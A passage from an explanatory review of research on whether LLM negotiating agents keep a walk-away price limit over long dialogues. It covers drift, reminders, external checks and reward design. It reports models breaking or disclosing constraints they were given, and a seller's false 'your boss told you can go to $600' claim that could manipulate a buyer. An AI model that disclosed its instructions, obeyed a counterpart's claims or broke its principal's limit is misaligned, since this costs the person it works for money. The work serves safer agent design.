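The number of rules affected compliance far more than their position did. Sonnet followed every rule in 94 percent of its essays with ten rules, 75 percent with twenty, 24 percent with forty and none with eighty. With eighty rules, every other model was also at or near zero.

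Some of that decline is compounding, as in a cumulative violation rate, because each added rule is another chance to fail. If Sonnet's failures were independent and equally likely for every rule, its failure rate per rule would be 0.6 percent with ten rules, 1.4 percent with twenty and 3.5 percent with forty. Compounding alone would have kept that rate constant. The rate rose even though the average rule got easier, since the five hardest rules were in every prompt and the added ones were simple word rules.

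Bergemann and colleagues gave their negotiators a long prompt, reasonably expecting more guidance to make violations less likely. Eliav's result is a reason to keep such a prompt short, but it does not show that a model would drop the rule the prompt marks as most important, because the score gives equal weight to a missing word and a wrong paragraph count.

#### Finding a fact in a long context

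The second experiment tested distance directly. Eliav generated a fictional universe of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could have learned the facts in training. Eliav then put between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of it into the context. Each question asked for a single fact, such as the name of a system's star.

Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered 98 to 100 percent of these questions correctly in every text format. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku fell to 38 percent on plain text but stayed above 80 percent on the same facts in other formats. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet got 67 to 87 percent right, depending on the format, and Gemini got at least 93 percent.

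A negotiation that grows by 1,100 tokens a round, as in Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, would need at least forty rounds to reach the length of the 64,000-token step. For models like these, looking up a limit after ten or twenty rounds should be easy. The lapses Kruthof found, in conversations averaging at most about 20,000 tokens, are therefore evidence that the difficulty is not in looking up the limit.

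#### The middle of the context

The older worry about position is that models use the start and end of a context better than the middle. According to Eliav, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) moved a relevant fact through a long input and found that accuracy across six model families followed a U-shaped curve. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested 18 commercial models on inputs of 10,000 to 500,000 tokens and found that none retrieved information reliably across its whole advertised window.

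Eliav's experiment gives some evidence on whether the dip survives in newer models, though it was not designed to. The facts lay 10, 50 and 90 percent of the way through the text, but Eliav reports only combined results for the three depths. If a third of the questions came from each depth and every error fell on the middle third, 98 percent accuracy overall would still mean about 94 percent accuracy on the middle questions. Any dip in the middle must therefore have been small for these five models on simple lookups up to 64,000 tokens. Above that length, overall accuracy is too low to show how accuracy varied with depth.

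A limit in the system prompt stays at the start of the context, where performance is high on the U-shaped curve, but a limit revised during the talks can end up in the middle. Suppose the phone buyer's principal cuts the limit from $500 to $400 after round four. In a transcript of the size that Bergemann and colleagues measured, the new figure would appear about 6,900 tokens in. It would be the newest text at first, but after round ten it would be almost exactly in the middle of 13,500 tokens, while the old figure would still be at the top. If newer models still have some of the old weakness in the middle of the context, a longer negotiation would make them more likely to miss the revised limit than the original one, and the buyer could pay $450 as if its limit were still $500. None of these experiments tests an instruction that replaces an earlier one.

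Near the top of their context range, models also increasingly declined to answer when Eliav asked about a false fact ("is that right?"). They agreed with the false fact at most 8.3 percent of the time in any condition. Haiku refused 90 percent of these questions at 128,000 tokens and none at 2,000. A buyer that failed by refusing to answer would stall instead of overpaying, which would cost less.

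### What carries over to bargaining

The low rate of agreement with false facts may not apply to a buyer whose seller writes that "your boss told you can go to $600", because Eliav asked each question once, of a model that had no history with the person asking. Other work on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is talking, suggests that this history matters. According to Eliav's summary, Prasad (2026) ran 80,433 trials on six models and found that whether the earlier conversation leaned towards agreement or correction affected sycophancy substantially more than its length did. That work is also unreviewed. If the finding holds for negotiators, a buyer that has spent nine rounds accepting the seller's points about battery health would be more at risk than one that has spent nine rounds disputing them, at the same number of tokens.

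A walk-away price is a single number, simpler than anything in Kruthof's briefs, and an offer cannot stretch it without breaking it. The judges' disagreements moved GPT-5.4's rate from 8 to 42 percent, but judges could not disagree about whether $510 exceeds a $500 limit. The knows-but-violates rates are therefore a very poor guide to how often a buyer would overpay. The rates for clearly broken constraints are a better guide, though they too come from proposals in which the model had to satisfy several requirements at once.

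Some of the persistence in Kruthof's conversations comes from the task, because a mistake the model adds to a research plan in round two stays there unless the model takes it out. In bargaining, each offer replaces the last, so a buyer that offers $510 by mistake and is refused can go back to $500, unless the rules forbid retreating.

The pressure also comes from a different person. Kruthof's user wrote the constraints and then asked for things that strained them. One possible explanation Kruthof lists is that a model could reasonably take the later request as a change of mind, even though its system prompt told it to refuse. A seller has no authority over the buyer's limit, so a model that kept track of who said what would not treat the seller's demands as changes to that limit. It is less certain that models do keep track, particularly if the software passes the seller's messages to the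 buyer in the slot normally used for a user's requests. Each counteroffer would then look like an instruction, and the jump that Flash-Lite showed at the first push could well appear in bargaining.

A scripted user also puts less pressure on a model than a seller with money at stake. Kruthof's user sent the same messages in the same order whatever the model wrote, while a seller adapts to the replies. If appealing to the phone's condition doesn't raise the model's offer but mentioning another buyer raises it by $20, the seller's next message will be about the other buyer.

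## Restating the limit and other ways to hold it

If a model holds to its walk-away limit less firmly as the transcript grows, the simplest remedy is to restate the limit. The phone buyer's software could add the line "your limit is $500" to the model's input before every offer. Some negotiating agents already receive messages during the talks, but those messages do more than restate the limit, so it is hard to tell how much of any effect comes from the restatement.

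### Reminders that also push for a deal

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, a study from Salesforce, had copies of the model Qwen3-235B bargain over a car. They had to settle ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. The system prompt stays the same throughout, but the software also gives the model a new instruction each turn. Once there is an offer on the table, the wording depends on the turn number:

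- turns 6 to 15: react to the offer, and push for better terms or accept
- turns 16 to 30: converge on a deal, because "any deal above your reservation value is better than no deal"
- turn 31 onwards: accept any offer above the reservation value, or make one final counteroffer

From turn 16, in the eighth round, the model therefore gets a reminder of its walk-away limit combined with pressure to settle. The reminder should make violations less likely, but the pressure could make them more likely. For the phone buyer, the equivalent would be "converge, since any price under $500 beats no deal". A buyer that then accepted $490 could be respecting its limit or giving in to the pressure. Because the wording changes at the same turn in every negotiation, an experimenter also couldn't separate the effect of the new wording from the effect of length.

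The last instruction might even loosen the limit. Under it, if the current offer is unacceptable, the model should make one more counteroffer and "prepare to accept their response". That clause does not repeat the condition that the response must be above the reservation value.

Cosentino and colleagues did not set out to test reminders, and their results can't show which effect is stronger because every group of agents negotiated with the turn-by-turn instructions. The software also closes a deal only if it beats both sides' reservation values, so no completed deal can violate either side's limit. Each reservation value is very low. It is the agent's score for a contract with every term at the worst end of its permitted range, so almost any permitted contract beats it.

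The language-model broker that Nguyen and colleagues compared with their pricing formula had a similar mixture in its prompt. The system prompt includes instructions never to exceed the broker's maximum rate and to walk away if the carrier won't come down, but also a statement that losing a load costs more than paying slightly more. Before each carrier message, the software adds a note with the round number and the number of rounds left. The broker therefore gets a reminder of the deadline every round, but the ceiling appears only in the system prompt.

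No published negotiation experiment appears to compare stating a limit once with repeating it during the talks. Such an experiment would need a third group of buyers that got an equally long reminder about something else, such as the phone's color, because any added message could change the talks. The evidence on restatement therefore comes from other kinds of dialogue.

### How long a reminder lasts

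Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off and that reminders lower the level at which it settles. They measured how far a model's probabilities for its next words differed from those of GPT-4.1 given the same conversation. In their model, this divergence, D, changes from one turn to the next:

- D next turn = D now + systematic change + noise − effect of any reminder

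If the systematic change is negative whenever D is large, D stops growing and fluctuates around an equilibrium. Dongre and colleagues estimated this equilibrium by fitting the line change in D = a + b × D and solving for the value of D at which the change is zero, −a/b.

In one test, three open models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, in a simulated shop or airline. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent, and a judge model's average scores rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. In another test, a model rewrote a passage each turn under fixed rules while the user asked for changes that conflicted with them. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to write between 100 and 130 words. It wrote 118, then 170, then 160. After a reminder in turn 4, it wrote 125.

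The estimated equilibria only partly support the claim that reminders lower them. With reminders, the estimate fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The evidence for the equilibrium itself is also weak. The fitted slope b was about −1.05 for the larger model without reminders, so D in one turn barely predicts D in the next. Random values scattered around a fixed average would also give a slope of −1, so the fit can't distinguish drift that has levelled off from no drift at all. For the smaller model with reminders, the slope was −2.44, which, taken literally, implies swings that get wider every turn.

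The measurements suggest that divergence did not keep growing over these short conversations. If the phone buyer's risk behaved the same way, a reminder's benefit could be short-lived, because whatever brings the risk to its usual level would do so again after the reminder. If the risk started at 0.2 percent in round one and closed half of the remaining distance to 2 percent each round, about 15 percent of ten-round negotiations would include a violation. If each reminder returned the risk to 0.2 percent and the climb then started again, reminders in rounds four and seven would cut that share to about 10 percent, and a reminder in every round would cut it to 2 percent.

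*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern of recovery and relapse in much longer dialogues. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, 14 per side, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's latest messages on an 18-item symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the student lost most of the symptoms described in its prompt.

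In some conversations, the model got a reminder after turns 8, 16 and 24. In others, software sent one whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from that conversation's first rating. The reminder either repeated the full persona description or asked the model in two sentences to remember its persona. A third kind was used only in the conversations where the score triggered reminders. For this kind, a separate model compared the student's current symptoms with those in the first rating and wrote a short instruction about what to correct.

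| Reminder | Timing | Points lost per four turns, after turn 8 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.39 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 1.86 | 22% |
| Two sentences | Triggered | 1.74 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 1.56 | 35% |
| Full persona | Triggered | 1.47 | 38% |
| Specific correction | Triggered | 0.32 | 87% |

Triggered timing was not consistently better than the fixed schedule. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the two-sentence reminder, which had no significant effect on the milder of the two personas. The 87 percent figure covers only the period after turn 8. Over the whole conversation, the median loss was 6.9 points with specific corrections, about two-thirds less than the 21.0 points without reminders. Leins and colleagues describe this comparison as exploratory because they did not test the parts of the correction separately.

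With the fixed schedule, the score held roughly steady over the stretches that included a reminder and fell by about five points over those that did not. The five-point drop includes the decline before the first reminder, so it somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The software removed each reminder from the model's input after one reply, which may explain why the effect faded quickly. Going from three reminders to five made only a small difference.

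A specific correction is easier to write for a price than for a personality. After the phone buyer offers $490, ordinary code can subtract that from the $500 limit and add "you can raise your offer by at most $10". The trigger is harder to adapt, because a buyer cannot take back a $510 offer once the seller has accepted it, whereas a student whose symptoms have faded can recover them four turns later. The software would have to act as the buyer's offers approach the limit, before a violation.

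Leaving the reminders in the transcript might make their effect last longer. In the earlier attention arithmetic, where every price in a ten-round transcript scored as highly as the limit, the limit got about 5 percent of the weight. One more copy of the limit would raise that to about 9 percent, and a copy in each of the ten rounds would raise it to about 35 percent. But attention weights are a poor guide to influence, and more weight may not be enough. The models in Kruthof's conversations could usually recite the constraints they broke, and pausing to review the brief hardly changed how often human raters found a clear violation.

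### When the principal changes the limit

Repeating the limit is risky if the limit later changes. If the buyer's transcript contains ten reminders of a $500 limit and then one message from the principal cutting it to $400, the model might keep basing its offers on $500. *Dead Text or Binding Clause?* (Zhu, 2026) measured this kind of failure in programming tasks. (This is a different Zhu from the one who led the tournament over cars and electronics.) Zhu calls it relapse when a model acts on a requirement that the user has withdrawn, which is the reverse of erosion.

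Zhu wrote scripted dialogues that asked for several empty extra functions in a program and later withdrew one of the requests. Zhu counted a relapse if the final program still contained the withdrawn function. Qwen3-8B, a small model, relapsed about 1 percent of the time with two such requests and 40 percent with eight. Two stronger models never relapsed in about 600 programs each. The relapse rate did not grow with the number of turns since the withdrawal, up to the eight turns tested. Old requirements therefore seem to interfere more when there are many of them and when the model is weak, but not as the dialogue gets longer.

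Zhu then compared three remedies on the small model, with 402 programs for each and the same limit on tokens and attempts:

- A checker asks for another attempt when it finds an error, but it does not know which requests the user has withdrawn. The relapse rate was 0.250.
- The checker knows about the withdrawals and reports any relapse to the model. The rate was 0.025.
- Software rewrites the dialogue beforehand as a single specification that contains only the requests still in force. The rate was 0.000.

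Most of the improvement came from giving the checker an up-to-date list. The rewriting added about 400 tokens per task. In a separate comparison, 6.0 percent of the answers to rewritten dialogues were in a format software could not read, compared with 0.2 percent for the original dialogues.

That comparison also tested single-sentence notes. It included an irrelevant note of similar length as a control, which a test of restated limits would also need. The relapse rate was 13.5 percent without a note and 14.0 percent with the irrelevant one. A note that the request no longer applied cut it to 8.7 percent, and a note that replaced the request with a positive instruction cut it to 4.7 percent. The gap between the last two is less certain, because Zhu treated that comparison as exploratory. For the phone buyer, "your limit is now $400" would be a better message than "the $500 limit no longer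 applies". Replacing the old figure in the system prompt would be better still, and it is simple, since the software sends the whole text again for every reply.

*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes REA, a system that automatically keeps instructions in the model's input. Despite its name, REA mainly manages what text goes into the model. Before each reply, a small classifier checks whether the user's latest message sets a lasting rule. If it does, REA puts the message in a block at the start of every later input. REA selects from the rest of the history by similarity to the current message and compresses some of the model's old replies.

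REA scored 8.18 on a test of whether Mistral 7B still followed an instruction from earlier in the conversation, while the ordinary model with its full history scored 5.76. The score fell to 1.95 when Hong and colleagues removed the instruction block but still selected the history by similarity. A message such as "don't pay more than $500" has little in common with a question about battery health, so selection by similarity can drop it when the seller changes the subject. REA's gain over the ordinary model is harder to explain, because the ordinary model's history also contained the instruction. The gain could come from the instruction's position, the shorter text around it or the additional training that REA requires.

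Removing the model's old replies seems to help too. A version of REA that kept them all scored 6.63, and one that discarded them all scored 7.89. If a buyer has been adding $15 a round, removing its old offers might break the pattern before it reaches $515. But without a record of having offered $480, the buyer might also go back and offer $450.

REA depends heavily on the classifier. When Hong and colleagues deliberately dropped all the lasting rules, the adherence score was about 2. In a test on 418 messages, the classifier caught 89 percent of the lasting rules. The block's update rule only adds messages, so if the principal cut the limit from $500 to $400, the block would contain both figures. If the software passes the seller's messages to the model in the user's slot, the classifier could also label "from now on, all offers must be above $550" as a rule for the buyer.

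### Keeping the reminder private

A reminder is safe only if the seller cannot read it. Leins and colleagues put their reminders only in the persona model's input, so the conversation partner never saw them. Software that keeps one transcript for both sides would show the seller the $500 limit in the first round.

A model that is privately reminded of its limit can still reveal it in its messages. Sellers in the house negotiations of *LLM Rationalis?* disclosed their limits against instructions, and when Xiang strengthened the prompt's influence, a model wrote about its instruction more often. Disclosing a limit costs the negotiator money even if it never breaks the limit. If the phone buyer's limit is $500 and the seller would take $420, settling midway at $460 gains the buyer $40. A seller who knows the buyer's limit has no reason to accept less than $500, which leaves the buyer with no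 gain.

Even a reminder that stays private may affect the buyer's own offers. Across 123 of the car negotiations in Cosentino and colleagues' study, the final price closely followed the first price anyone proposed and was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. If models rely this heavily on figures in the text, seeing a $500 limit before every offer could draw the buyer's offers towards $500. Stating the limit together with a lower target, such as $425, might reduce this effect, but nobody seems to have tested it.

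### Letting a formula set the price

A developer can also have a formula, rather than the model, set the price, as Nguyen and colleagues did in their freight system. Their formula uses only the numbers, so the carrier's arguments don't affect it. It follows the standard concession curve, with one addition for targets that change during the negotiation.

If the phone buyer's price range starts at $350, its target is $425 and it concedes evenly over ten rounds, it offers $387.50 in round five. Suppose the target then drops to $400. The plain formula would offer $380 in round six, which the seller would see as going back on an offer. The system of Nguyen and colleagues instead finds the point on the new curve that matches the last offer, rounds up to the next whole step and continues from there. The buyer offers $390 in round six, $395 in round seven and $400 from round eight on. (The full system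 would also recalculate the shape of the curve, which this example keeps constant.)

The formula's drawback is that it loses deals, mostly with stubborn carriers. Against the same scripted carriers, it closed 64.4 percent of negotiations and the language-model broker closed 69.6 percent, a gap small enough to be chance. The gap was much wider with carriers that hardly move from their opening price, where the formula closed 4.4 percent and the language model 32.9 percent. With carriers that open very high and concede slowly, the formula closed 24.4 percent and the language model 60.9 percent. When the formula did close a deal, it saved 69 percent of the price range, compared with 64 percent for the language model.

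Most of these losses come from the formula's target, not its ceiling. The formula stops at its target and accepts nothing worse than its own next offer, so a buyer with a target of $425 gets no deal with a phone seller who won't go below $450, even though buying at $450 would be worth $50 to the buyer. A developer could recover such deals by setting the target at or near the limit, but the buyer would then pay more in the others. Nguyen and colleagues also don't report how many of the language model's deals were above the ceiling, so the comparison doesn't show how many violations the formula prevented.

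Holding an offer when the target drops below it also loses deals. This happened in 3.2 percent of the formula's negotiations in the main experiment, and only 29.7 percent of those ended in agreement, compared with 65.1 percent overall.

The one way the limit can still fail in this design is for the language model to write the wrong price in its message, such as $510 where the formula produced $410. Nguyen and colleagues' test against language-model carriers did not cover this mistake, because the broker's messages came from templates. Software could guard against it by inserting the price into the message or by comparing the figure the model wrote with the formula's output.

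### Checks outside the model

With an external check, the model still does the bargaining, but ordinary program code between it and the counterpart compares each binding price with the limit and blocks any that are worse. Comparing 510 with 500 doesn't depend on the transcript, so the check is as reliable in round fifty as in round one.

The check has to cover acceptances as well as offers, since a buyer that never offers more than $500 can still say yes to $510. It also has to use the price that binds the buyer. If the buyer enters $500 in a form but writes "fine, $520 then" in the message, a check on the form alone will miss the $520. This isn't a problem in Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, where only the structured commands were binding, but a human seller who receives the message may treat $520 as the offer. If the seller offers the phone at $490 plus $25 for delivery, the code also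 needs a rule for whether the limit includes delivery.

When the check blocks an offer, the software needs a rule for what happens next. In the freight market of de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, the model gets two more tries before it forfeits the negotiation. Forfeiting protects the limit but gives up any deal that was still possible. Repeating the last permitted offer would let the negotiation continue. Neither option makes the buyer negotiate better. If the buyer has lost track of its limit and runs into the check every round, its offers will stay at exactly $500, where a deal is worth nothing to it, and the seller may work out the limit when the offers suddenly stop rising. A developer who logs the blocked attempts could at least see in which rounds they occur.

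Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *StateGate*, offer a systematic way to decide which instructions to turn into checks. They designed it for agents that carry out long procedures, such as searching for security flaws in software, and not for negotiators. An instruction qualifies for conversion only if it passes four tests, and a $500 limit does well on the first three:

- A program can decide whether the agent has met it. A price is either within $500 or not.
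- There is lasting evidence for the program to inspect. The record of offers and acceptances provides it.
- It applies across stages of the task, so that there is a clear point at which to run the check. For the buyer, that point is just before any offer or acceptance goes out.
- Deleting the sentence from the prompt would lose nothing. Here the limit fails.

The buyer uses its $500 limit to plan concessions, judge whether $480 is a good price and decide when to walk away, as well as to avoid violations. If the sentence stating the limit were removed, the buyer would learn the limit only when the check caught an offer above it. By Huang and colleagues' rule, the sentence should therefore stay in the prompt, and the check should supplement it.

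They claim to prove that agents always comply with a constraint in checkable form, at any context length, while compliance with an instruction in ordinary language decays exponentially as the context grows. The first claim is close to true by definition if the agent cannot bypass the check. The second is harder to reconcile with measurements. Xiang found that the prompt's influence decayed more slowly, and text length explained little of the lapses in Kruthof's conversations. An external check is worth having even if the second claim is wrong, because violations also occur when the risk stays constant.

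Another of their principles is to keep the official record separate from anything the agent reports. For the phone buyer, the $500 limit should be stored where the model can't change it. Otherwise a seller who says "your boss told me you can go to $600" could persuade the model to raise the figure that the check uses. When the principal does change the limit, the new figure has to go into both the check and the prompt. If the principal lowers it to $400 and only the check is updated, the model will go on bargaining towards $500 while the code blocks everything above the new limit.

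### Training the model to hold its limit

Reinforcement learning can make a model break its limit less often without adding anything to its prompt, but the result depends on the details of the reward. In Bergemann and colleagues' experiment, the training made the smaller model break its limit more often.

For example, suppose a developer wants the phone buyer to close more deals and adds a bonus of 20 to the payoff for any agreement. A purchase at $510 then scores 20 − 10 = 10, while walking away scores 0, so training would favor any price up to $519 over leaving. To protect the limit, the reward must make every violation score less than walking away, for example by giving a large penalty and no bonus for any price above $500. If the penalty is too harsh, though, a buyer unsure of its arithmetic might learn to leave even at an acceptable price such as $495. Training on negotiations where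 no price is acceptable to both sides, and rewarding the buyer for leaving them, would teach it when walking away is right.

Rewards can also target consistency over a whole conversation. According to Leins and colleagues, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for staying in persona across many turns and cut their inconsistency by more than 55 percent. This result is encouraging for walk-away limits, but a limit needs a larger reduction, and an instruction to stay in persona is different in kind from an instruction to hold a price.

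Training usually requires access to the model's weights, which companies seldom give to users of their commercial models. It also reduces the risk of a broken limit but does not eliminate it. Even the larger model in Bergemann and colleagues' experiment could have broken its limit in as many as one negotiation in 400. Their negotiations lasted at most ten rounds, so they do not show how either model would behave in round thirty.
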